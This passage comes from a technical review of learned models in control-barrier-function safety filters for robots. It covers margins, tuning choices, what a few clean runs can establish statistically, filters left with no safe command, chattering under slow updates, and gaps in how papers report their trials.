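| Go2 quadruped, ramp | Mestres and colleagues | Disturbances | Estimated | – | 5 | 1 failed run |
| Go2 quadruped, obstacles | Rober and colleagues | Margin | Estimated in simulation | Yes | – | – |
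| Robotarium robots | Emam and colleagues | Motor errors | Estimated | In one of two trials | 2 | None |
| Hummingbird quadrotor | Fisac and colleagues | Residual in the motion | Estimated | No | – | No crash |
| Franka arm | Zhang and colleagues | Residual in the barrier condition | Estimated | No | – | None |
| Scale car | Fan and colleagues | Residual acceleration | Estimated | No | 1 shown | – |
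| Quadrotor, drops and swinging load | Cosner and colleagues, 2023 | Distribution of residuals | Estimated | Yes | At least 50 drops, 14 load flights | None |
| G1 humanoid | *SHIELD* | Distribution of residuals | Estimated | Yes | – | – |
| Nano-quadrotor | *Neural Barriers* | Residual and its error | Estimated | No | 5 per version | 0.4 to 1.4% of the time |
| Quadrotor in a passage | *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* | Limits on the wind | Estimated | Yes | 10 | 1 failed attempt |
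| Brushbot | Ohnishi and colleagues | The whole motion model | A constant of unknown size | – | 1 | Some |

Of the 19 entries, ten used an estimated margin, two used a tuned margin and six had no margin in the filter. The remaining entry, the brushbot, cannot be classified. No robot used a verified or assumption-based bound.

Some of these labels are judgement calls. AMBER-3M would count as tuned if its wider stones were treated as part of the filter. The Franka arm counts as estimated because its error band came from data, although the paper does not give the multiplier. The table leaves out filters used only for comparison, such as the one on the humanoid TOCABI, and studies that learned the barrier function instead of the robot's motion.

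The counts describe these papers and not the whole field, because the papers are not a random sample and some researchers appear repeatedly. Aaron Ames, for example, co-authored at least six of them.

### Worst-case margins that stayed in simulation

The robots ran without theoretical bounds partly by choice. For the A1, the AMBER-3M biped and the nano-quadrotor in *Neural Barriers*, researchers tried a worst-case margin in simulation and did not use it on the hardware. The margin kept h positive each time, but the A1 stopped short of its goal, the biped walked badly and the quadrotor stayed metres away from the obstacle.

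Cosner and colleagues describe it as common practice for engineers to give up the theoretical guarantee and tune the robustness settings to get good performance. One reason is that if engineers design the camera, the planner and the leg controller to each allow for its largest error, the complete robot has to allow for all of those errors at once, even if they almost never coincide.

The theorem in *Neural Barriers* assumes limits on several rates of change, and some are much easier to check than others. The network's layers were built to limit how fast the learned residual changes from state to state. The researchers used experiments to estimate limits on how fast the real and predicted states change. They had a value for the true residual's rate of change only in simulation.

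Before driving the truck, Alan and colleagues also checked whether some command could always satisfy the barrier condition. They plotted the condition over a range of distances and speeds and found that one always could, assuming that the leader never braked harder than 10 m/s², the truck obeyed its commands exactly and its brakes had no limit. This established that the barrier function suited the nominal model, but the check did not cover the late braking that caused the violations.

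### Settings that can hide a poor model

An estimated margin usually includes at least one hand-picked number. Emam and colleagues doubled the standard deviation, Pan and colleagues chose 90 percent coverage, and the G1's user chose an acceptable risk. Other settings also affect safety, though they aren't called margins, and any of them can keep h positive when the learned model is poor.

**The decay rate** γ limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge. Suppose the wall robot is 20 cm from the wall and an uncovered push of 0.15 m/s lasts for one second. With γ = 2, the robot crosses the line after 0.65 seconds. With γ = 0.2, crossing would take 1.2 seconds, so the push ends while h is still about 3 cm. The model error is the same in both cases. But if the push continued, the lower γ would be worse, because the robot would settle 75 cm past the line instead of 7.5 cm.

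This also makes it hard to compare papers. Pan and colleagues set both rate constants to 2 in their 2025 simulations and to 3 in those for *Neural Barriers*. When the wall robot commands its acceleration instead of its speed, its overrun under a steady push is inversely proportional to the product of the two constants. Raising that product from 4 to 9 would alone cut the overrun by more than half. Comparisons within each paper are unaffected because all its filters used the same constants.

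The confidence multiplier can make the prediction unnecessary for safety. The wall robot's Gaussian process with the shorter length scale predicted a push of 0.06 m/s with a spread of 0.16 m/s, while the true push was 0.3 m/s. Without the prediction, a margin of twice the spread would still allow for 0.32 m/s and keep the robot safe.

A trust weight can conceal a bad network if the original filter is cautious enough. Suppose the highest safe speed is 0.2 m/s, the original filter allows 0.1 m/s and the network's filter allows 0.6 m/s. With a weight of 0.1 on the network, the robot drives at 0.15 m/s, which is safe only because of the original filter. This could not happen on the physical Segway, because the weight went straight from 0 to 1.

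An inflated obstacle radius absorbs an overrun before it becomes a collision. If the filter's line is 10 cm in front of the wall, a robot that overruns the line by 7.5 cm touches nothing. A collision count would show no failure, and h calculated from the wall itself would stay positive, so the violation appears only in the h that the filter used.

**Slack variables** let the filter return a command even when none satisfies its condition. Suppose a bad model predicts a push of 2 m/s toward the wall. The filter would have to reverse at 1.6 m/s, but the motor can manage only 0.5 m/s. With a heavy penalty on slack, the solver reverses at 0.5 m/s and h rises. The robot therefore looks safe in a plot of h, though a plot of the slack would show that the filter was not meeting its condition. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) keeps the motor limits fixed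 and lets the solver relax the learned barrier conditions. It leaves hardware tests to future work.

Some filters don't need slack. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues assumed that their program always had a solution, and they report that it never failed to find one in simulation or on the robot. For the A1, Cosner and colleagues treated a filter without a solution as unsafe. They also capped the A1's forward speed at 0.3 m/s, so at 20 commands a second it could move only about 1.5 cm between updates. This made the obstacle test easier for any model.

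Poor tuning of competing methods can also make a new method look better by comparison. *Neural Barriers* reports two results for a competing adaptive filter in a simulation where a disturbance pulled the robot toward an obstacle. The filter had no violations when the researchers had tuned its learning gain, but it was in violation 94 percent of the time with the gain set to 1.

In the car-like robot tests for *ORN-CBF*, the learned filters also updated more often than the planners they beat, at 200 times a second compared with 20. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* acknowledges that a filter running at the higher rate can react sooner. Some of the advantage may have come from the faster updates rather than from what the filters had learned.

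### Isolating the model's contribution

To measure what a learned model adds, researchers could run three versions of the same filter:

1. the nominal model with a constant margin
2. the learned prediction with a constant margin
3. the learned prediction with its own estimated margin

The researchers would keep the decay rate, obstacle radius, slack penalties, speed limits and update rate the same in all three versions. They would adjust the margins until each version kept the robot at the same average distance from the obstacle, and then compare violations on new runs. Comparing the first two versions would show how much the prediction helps, and comparing the last two would show how much estimating its uncertainty helps.

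The comparison can favour learning only if the model's error also varies during the test. If a steady push of 0.3 m/s acts everywhere, a constant margin of 0.3 gives the wall robot the same speed limit as a perfect model. If the push acts in only half the room, the constant margin limits the robot to 0.1 m/s at 20 cm everywhere, while a perfect model allows 0.4 m/s in the calm half.

The quadrotor drop test by Cosner and colleagues came closest to this design, but every filter with a correction kept the quadrotor safe, so the test was too easy to show differences in safety between those filters.

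### What a few clean runs can establish

If a robot fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

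Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 runs without a failure. At 150 seconds each, the length of the 2026 nano-quadrotor flights, those runs would take about 125 hours. The count would have to restart if the margin changed. With one failure in ten attempts, as in the windy passage, the upper limit on the failure rate is 39 percent at the same confidence level.

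The formula assumes independent runs under the same conditions. Five flights contain tens of thousands of filter updates, but one gust affects many updates in a row, so they are not independent tests. The A1's 30 runs cannot be pooled either, because the settings kept changing. The tests for *ORN-CBF* were better designed in this respect, with ten runs per method and randomly placed obstacles. Even ten runs without a failure would provide little evidence about obstacles placed in some other way.

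Small samples also make it hard to tell two filters apart. Suppose each filter gets five runs, and the ordinary one fails twice while the learned one never does. If the filters were equally good, both failures would occur with the ordinary one 22 percent of the time. If the ordinary filter instead failed four times and the learned one never did, that chance would be about 2 percent.

Choosing the best setting after seeing the results can also make it look safer than it is. If nine settings each failed in half of all runs and each were tested three times, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one had no failures. On the truck, five of nine settings had no violations, which is too many to explain this way. But three clean runs with the setting that Alan and colleagues feature most still leave a wide range of possible failure rates, and the researchers had already used those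 runs to judge the setting. A fair test would fix the setting first and then collect new runs.

Reporting the lowest h in every run would make a small sample more informative. Five runs with lowest values between 20 and 22 cm are more reassuring than five with lowest values between 1 and 22 cm, though neither set includes a safety violation. Estimating a failure rate from those values still requires an assumption about rare, large errors, which a handful of runs cannot test.

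### The case for tuned margins

Tuning is defensible because engineers have to set the constants somehow. Even when a theorem's constant hasn't been checked, they can use the theorem to work out which setting to change and what they would lose by changing it. Alan and colleagues present their method as a cycle of designing, testing and redesigning. The theory led them to a margin that shrinks with distance, and they found in tests which versions of it kept the truck safe.

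Testing also captures effects that the theorem leaves out. When Alan and colleagues added the truck's recorded braking error to their simulation, the simulated truck failed as the real one had. The robust filter kept the simulated truck safe under the same error. An engineer can use such a simulation to reject bad settings without risking a truck, although the simulation covers only errors like the recorded one.

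These are good reasons to tune a margin, but they do not turn the theorem into a guarantee for the robot. Once someone has chosen the constants by watching the robot, the evidence for safety is a small sample of test runs rather than a certificate. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues (2023) write in their survey, *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, that missing safety certificates often keep new control designs from wide use outside research.

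*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by whether they encourage safe behaviour, ensure it with a stated probability or guarantee it. It also lists checking a method's assumptions before the robot operates as an open problem. The levels describe the safety a method provides if its assumptions hold, so a paper can present a method from one of the higher levels but run its robot with a margin that lacks that assurance.

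A paper can avoid this confusion by saying which kind of support it has. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* states that its experiments support its safety requirements empirically but do not verify them formally. For a tuned margin, the most useful further evidence is a test in conditions that were not used for tuning. Cosner and colleagues partly did this when they tried the A1's final setting on other obstacle layouts. They show the results in a video but do not report the number of runs or violations.

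## Failures that appeared while the model was being learned

A robot collects data by moving, so it has to run for a while on a model that is still wrong. The table lists seven causes of failure in this period, with the strongest evidence for each. Two of them, running out of safe commands and updating too slowly, can also occur in filters with fixed models, and the hardware evidence for both comes from such filters.

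| Cause | Where it was seen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data gathered under a filter known to violate | Hardware | The Segway broke its pitch-rate limit with the original filter |
| Too little data | Hardware | A nano-quadrotor with a short warm start came 12 cm inside its limit |
| A disturbance that changes before the model does | Hardware | The Hummingbird quadrotor hit the ground after researchers switched on a fan |
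| Noise from differentiating measurements | Predicted by theory | No reported violation traced to it |
| Data from states the new controller does not visit | Simulation | Margins meant to cover 95% of errors covered as little as 3% |
| No safe command left | Simulation with a learned model, hardware with a fixed one | A simulated car and a small balancing robot |
| Updates too slow or badly timed | Hardware with a fixed model | A small quadrotor left its safe set while its thrust swung up and down |

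### Too little data, or the wrong data

Some training procedures include safety violations. Taylor and colleagues trained the Segway's networks on runs with a filter that broke its limit, and the AMBER-3M biped's uncorrected filter missed its target by up to 9.2 cm. The Robotarium robots avoided this by starting with a wide fixed error band, which they replaced after 50 measurements. Such caution is easy for a slow wheeled robot, which can stop, but may not work for a biped that has to keep stepping.

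The effect of too little data is clearest in the 2026 nano-quadrotor flights, where waiting longer to start training made the largest violations much smaller. In the matching simulations, coverage was low at first.

A model can also become outdated during a run, as the Hummingbird's did when the fan came on. In the 2025 nano-quadrotor study, one round of training took 1.33 seconds. The wall robot with an uncovered push of 0.15 m/s crossed its line in 0.65 seconds, so it would have crossed before a training round of that length finished.

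Estimating the derivative of h from measurements adds further error. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) calculates each training value as the change in h between two updates, divided by the time between them, minus the nominal prediction. If the wall robot measures its distance to within 1 mm, 100 times a second, the result can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, four times the original margin of 0.05 m/s. Measuring over 0.1 seconds reduces the error to 0.02 m/s but blurs any sudden change. Fitting a model to many measurements averages out much of the noise, but a margin computed directly from the raw errors includes all of it and may be far too wide.

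The mismatch between old data and new states has appeared clearly only in simulation. The Segway test repeated one speed profile, so the mismatch had little chance to appear there.

### When no safe command is left

Suppose the wall robot is 5 cm from the wall, with an estimated push of 0.1 m/s and a margin of 0.3 m/s. With γ = 2, the filter requires

u ≤ 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.3,

so the robot has to reverse at 0.3 m/s. If its motor can manage only 0.2 m/s, no available command satisfies the condition and the quadratic program has no solution. Engineers call such a program infeasible.

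Whether the robot is in danger depends on the strength of the push. If the push is 0.1 m/s, reversing at full power, 0.2 m/s, moves the robot away from the wall. If the push is 0.3 m/s, the robot still moves toward the wall at 0.1 m/s and hits it half a second later. In either case, the software has to send the motor a command. A filter with slack would reverse at 0.2 m/s. A filter without slack needs a separate rule, and if that rule stops the motor, even the weaker push would carry the robot into the wall.

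A stronger motor does not always help, because the robot may also be unsure what its motor does. Castañeda and colleagues learn both parts of the residual with a Gaussian process, so their margin depends on the command. If the errors in the push and in the motor's effect are independent, the margin is

β√(σ_d² + σ_g²u²),

where σ_d is the spread of the push, σ_g is the spread of the motor's effect and β is the multiplier. Let βσ_d be 0.3 m/s, as before, and let the motor's estimated effect be 1, meaning that the robot moves at the commanded speed. If βσ_g is 0.6, the robot has to reverse at 0.375 m/s instead of 0.3. If βσ_g is 1.2, reversing harder adds more to the margin than to the predicted benefit, and no command is enough, however large. The filter cannot rule out that the motor is wired backwards.

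This problem can go unnoticed until the robot needs to brake. With βσ_g at 1.2, staying still is an acceptable command when the robot is 20 cm from the wall, but at about 13 cm no acceptable command remains.

Castañeda and colleagues derive exact conditions for a safe command to exist at a given state. Their simplest test uses w, the list of estimated effects of each command on dh/dt, and Σ, the matrix describing the uncertainty in those effects. The computer finds λ†, the smallest eigenvalue of

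β²Σ − wwᵀ.

If λ† is negative, the estimated effect of the command outweighs its uncertainty in at least one direction, and a large enough command in that direction satisfies the condition. The filter can still fail on a real robot, because that command may exceed the motor's limit. If λ† is positive, the filter may still work, because the robot may be far enough from the edge to need no help from its motor. With a single command, λ† is (βσ_g)² − w². For the wall robot, it is −0.64 when βσ_g is 0.6 and +0.44 when βσ_g is 1.2.

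The method was tested on a simulated car that was twice as heavy as its model specified and had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The first run used the uncorrected filter until the car got too close. Later runs used the learned filter and were set to stop if the car became unsafe or had no safe command left. Whenever one of these runs stopped early, it was because the car had run out of safe commands. After seven runs and 189 measurements, the car could complete the task. Stopping a simulated run is harmless, but a real car would still be closing on the vehicle ahead, with no command that its filter allowed.

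### Testing the brakes before they are needed

A car that is speeding up on an open road collects plenty of data about accelerating but very little about braking, which it needs to do when it catches up with the vehicle ahead. In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) therefore make the car test its brakes in advance.

The software computes λ† at every step. While λ† is safely below zero, the ordinary filter runs and the software adds a measurement to the model at regular intervals. When λ† rises to a threshold just below zero, the software applies a command in the direction that best balances effect and uncertainty, then adds the measured response to the model. Engineers call this event-triggered data collection, because the state of the model determines when to collect data.

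The wall robot shows why this works. Suppose its uncertainty about the motor is at the high value, with βσ_g = 1.2. While it still has room, the robot reverses once at 0.2 m/s and measures the result exactly, and it matches the prediction. That single measurement lowers βσ_g to about 0.94 and makes λ† negative. The filter also now has data on the effect of reversing at 0.2 m/s. If the push and the motor behave the same way 5 cm from the wall, the filter can approve the same command there, which is within the motor's limit.

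In the 2022 simulation, the car started with no data, 100 m behind a slower vehicle. It performed occasional braking tests on the open road and kept a safe distance throughout. Without these tests, but with the regular measurements, the filter ran out of safe commands and the car became unsafe. With good data from the start, the car needed no braking tests. The unexplained braking might be unpleasant for a passenger and dangerous for the driver behind.

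The guarantee assumes that λ† is negative at the start and that the Gaussian process's error band is valid, which again requires a limit on the residual's norm. *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) adds that the earlier rule may demand arbitrarily large test commands, so its guarantee can fail on a robot with motor limits. The paper's own method calculates in advance how strong a test command has to be and adds a margin for the time between updates, but it requires the engineer to know a minimum for the motor's effect.

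Their guarantee also weakens with each model update. If the chance of failure between two updates is at most δ, then after N updates the guaranteed chance of safety is 1 − Nδ. With δ = 0.01, it falls to zero after 100 updates. They suggest shrinking δ as the run goes on, which widens the error band. Both event-triggered methods were tested only on simulated cruise control, so these studies don't show that a physical robot can make such tests safely.

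### Chattering and slow updates

A real filter holds each command until the next update, but the basic barrier theorem assumes the filter adjusts the command continuously. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which holding the command causes violations even with frequent updates.

They used a barrier for a quadrotor that moves only up and down:

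h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4ż²,

where z is its height in metres and ż its vertical speed. Thrust changes the speed, so it enters dh/dt multiplied by −8ż. At the moment when the quadrotor is still, thrust has no effect on dh/dt, and the filter lets any command through. By the next update the quadrotor is moving. Its speed is still small, so the filter may need a very large thrust to satisfy the condition. That thrust can overcorrect, and the command then swings back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

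In a test on a physical Crazyflie 2.1 quadrotor, the model was fixed and the filter updated the thrust command every 0.167 seconds. The proposed thrust was 5 percent too weak to hover, so the quadrotor would have sunk without a filter. With the standard filter, the thrust swung between 14 percent below and 37 percent above the hovering value, and the quadrotor left the safe set. Holding the strongest upward command for one interval would change its speed by about 0.6 m/s, but the maximum speed the barrier allows is 0.5 m/s. A similar filter also chattered and violated its barrier in a simulation with 1,000 updates a second, so a faster computer does not fully solve the problem.

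They also flew three remedies:

- A penalty favoured hovering thrust whenever thrust had little effect on dh/dt. Some chattering remained, but it stayed within about 2 percent of the quadrotor's weight, and there were no violations.
- A rotated safe set moved the states where the filter has no influence away from where the quadrotor settles. This removed both the chattering and the violations.
- Five straight-edged barriers replaced the ellipse. The chattering stopped, but the quadrotor slightly violated the new, smaller safe set while staying inside the original one.

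A follow-up paper, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024), shows that this problem is common. If a single smooth barrier defines a bounded safe set and the command acts the same way in every state, the filter always has no influence in at least one state on the set's edge. The Segway's elliptical barrier has such states wherever the pitch rate is zero, and a perfect learned model would not remove them.

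The follow-up uses two overlapping barriers, arranged so that at least one always has influence. On a real quadrotor with 60 updates a second, a single barrier led to oscillation and violations, while the pair kept the quadrotor safe. The researchers also calculated how much to shrink the safe set to allow for the time between updates. At 10,000 updates a second, their simulated system needed only a tiny reduction. At 100 updates a second, the shrunken sets left no safe command. Two barriers still worked in simulation at that rate without the reduction, but the guarantee no longer applied. The 60 Hz flights are therefore better evidence for using two barriers than for the theorem.

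Slow updates also caused a failure on a small balancing robot. In *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC*, Schilliger, Lew and colleagues (2021) tested a mini-Segway that had to move 0.7 m without falling. A planner that enforced the barrier condition 100 times a second ran out of safe commands soon after the move began, and the robot became unsafe. The robot stayed safe with Tube-CBF, which plans within a smaller safe set and reserves part of the motor voltage for a second controller that corrects drift from the planned motion.

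The reserve was 1.8 of the available 5.4 volts. The researchers first calculated an allowance, but it proved too conservative, so they tuned the reserve to a value that worked well. They also developed a condition that covers every state the robot could reach before the next update. It was too strict for the real robot's fast motion, and they tested it only in simulation. None of these tests used a learned model.

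### Timing errors that look like model errors

A learning algorithm learns only from the difference between predicted and measured motion, and bad timing can produce the same difference as a wrong model. Suppose the wall robot updates six times a second and starts 20 cm from the wall at 0.4 m/s. One update later it is about 13 cm away, and the filter lowers the command to 0.27 m/s. If the motor responds one update late, the log shows a command of 0.27 m/s and a measured speed of 0.40 m/s, just as it would if something were pushing the robot toward the wall at 0.13 m/s.

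A network trained on this log would learn a push that does not exist. The correction might help on similar runs, since it makes the robot brake earlier. But when the robot speeds up, the same delay looks like a push away from the wall, and a filter that used data from those moments could let the robot approach the wall too fast the next time. Changing the update rate could also make the correction wrong.

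The class-8 truck responded late, and its safety filter used a tuned margin to cover the delay. This is reasonable if the margin is large enough, but it treats a predictable delay as an arbitrary disturbance.

The cause of the mini-Segway failure is similarly unclear. Schilliger and colleagues attribute it to the time between updates, but Tube-CBF's second controller would also correct drift caused by a wrong model, so its success cannot show which error was responsible. Brunke and colleagues say the slight violations with five barriers could also have come from the model or from the slow updates.

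Two simple tests would help separate the causes. The first is to hold the command steady. Once the motor has caught up, the effect of a fixed delay disappears, but the effect of a real push remains. The second is to double the update rate, which should shrink errors from holding commands too long but won't change a motor that is 20 percent too strong. Both tests should come before training, because a network can fit a timing fault and so hide it.

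### Runs that papers leave out

Suppose a robot makes ten attempts. In four, the filter finds no safe command and an operator catches the robot before the barrier function h reaches zero. The other six finish without a violation. A paper that reported "six runs, no violations" would be accurate about violations but would omit the 40 percent of attempts in which the filter failed.

Published accounts of the hardware trials seldom give enough detail to rule this out. Six of the 19 entries in the table of margins have no run count. Papers also rarely report how many runs an operator stopped, how often the solver failed, or whether the researchers discarded training episodes because of a sensor fault or a poor fit. Discarded episodes matter even when the reason is sound, because sensor faults and poor fits can make a learned filter unsafe. The 2021 cruise-control study is more open than most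 because it plots the unfinished learning runs along with the final one, but those runs were simulated.

The follow-up by Brunke and colleagues links to its simulation code and a video of the flights, and their earlier paper links to a video. Neither mentions flight logs, so a reader can rerun the follow-up's simulations but cannot check how many flights the researchers made. The plots and averages in the papers on learned filters don't let a reader check the number of tests either.

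A useful log would include every attempt and the reason it ended. For each update, it would record the model version in use, when the sensors took their measurements, when the motor received its command, the proposed and filtered commands, the barrier value h, any slack, and whether the solver succeeded. An outsider could then tell whether a violation followed a bad prediction, a late command or a filter with no safe command left.
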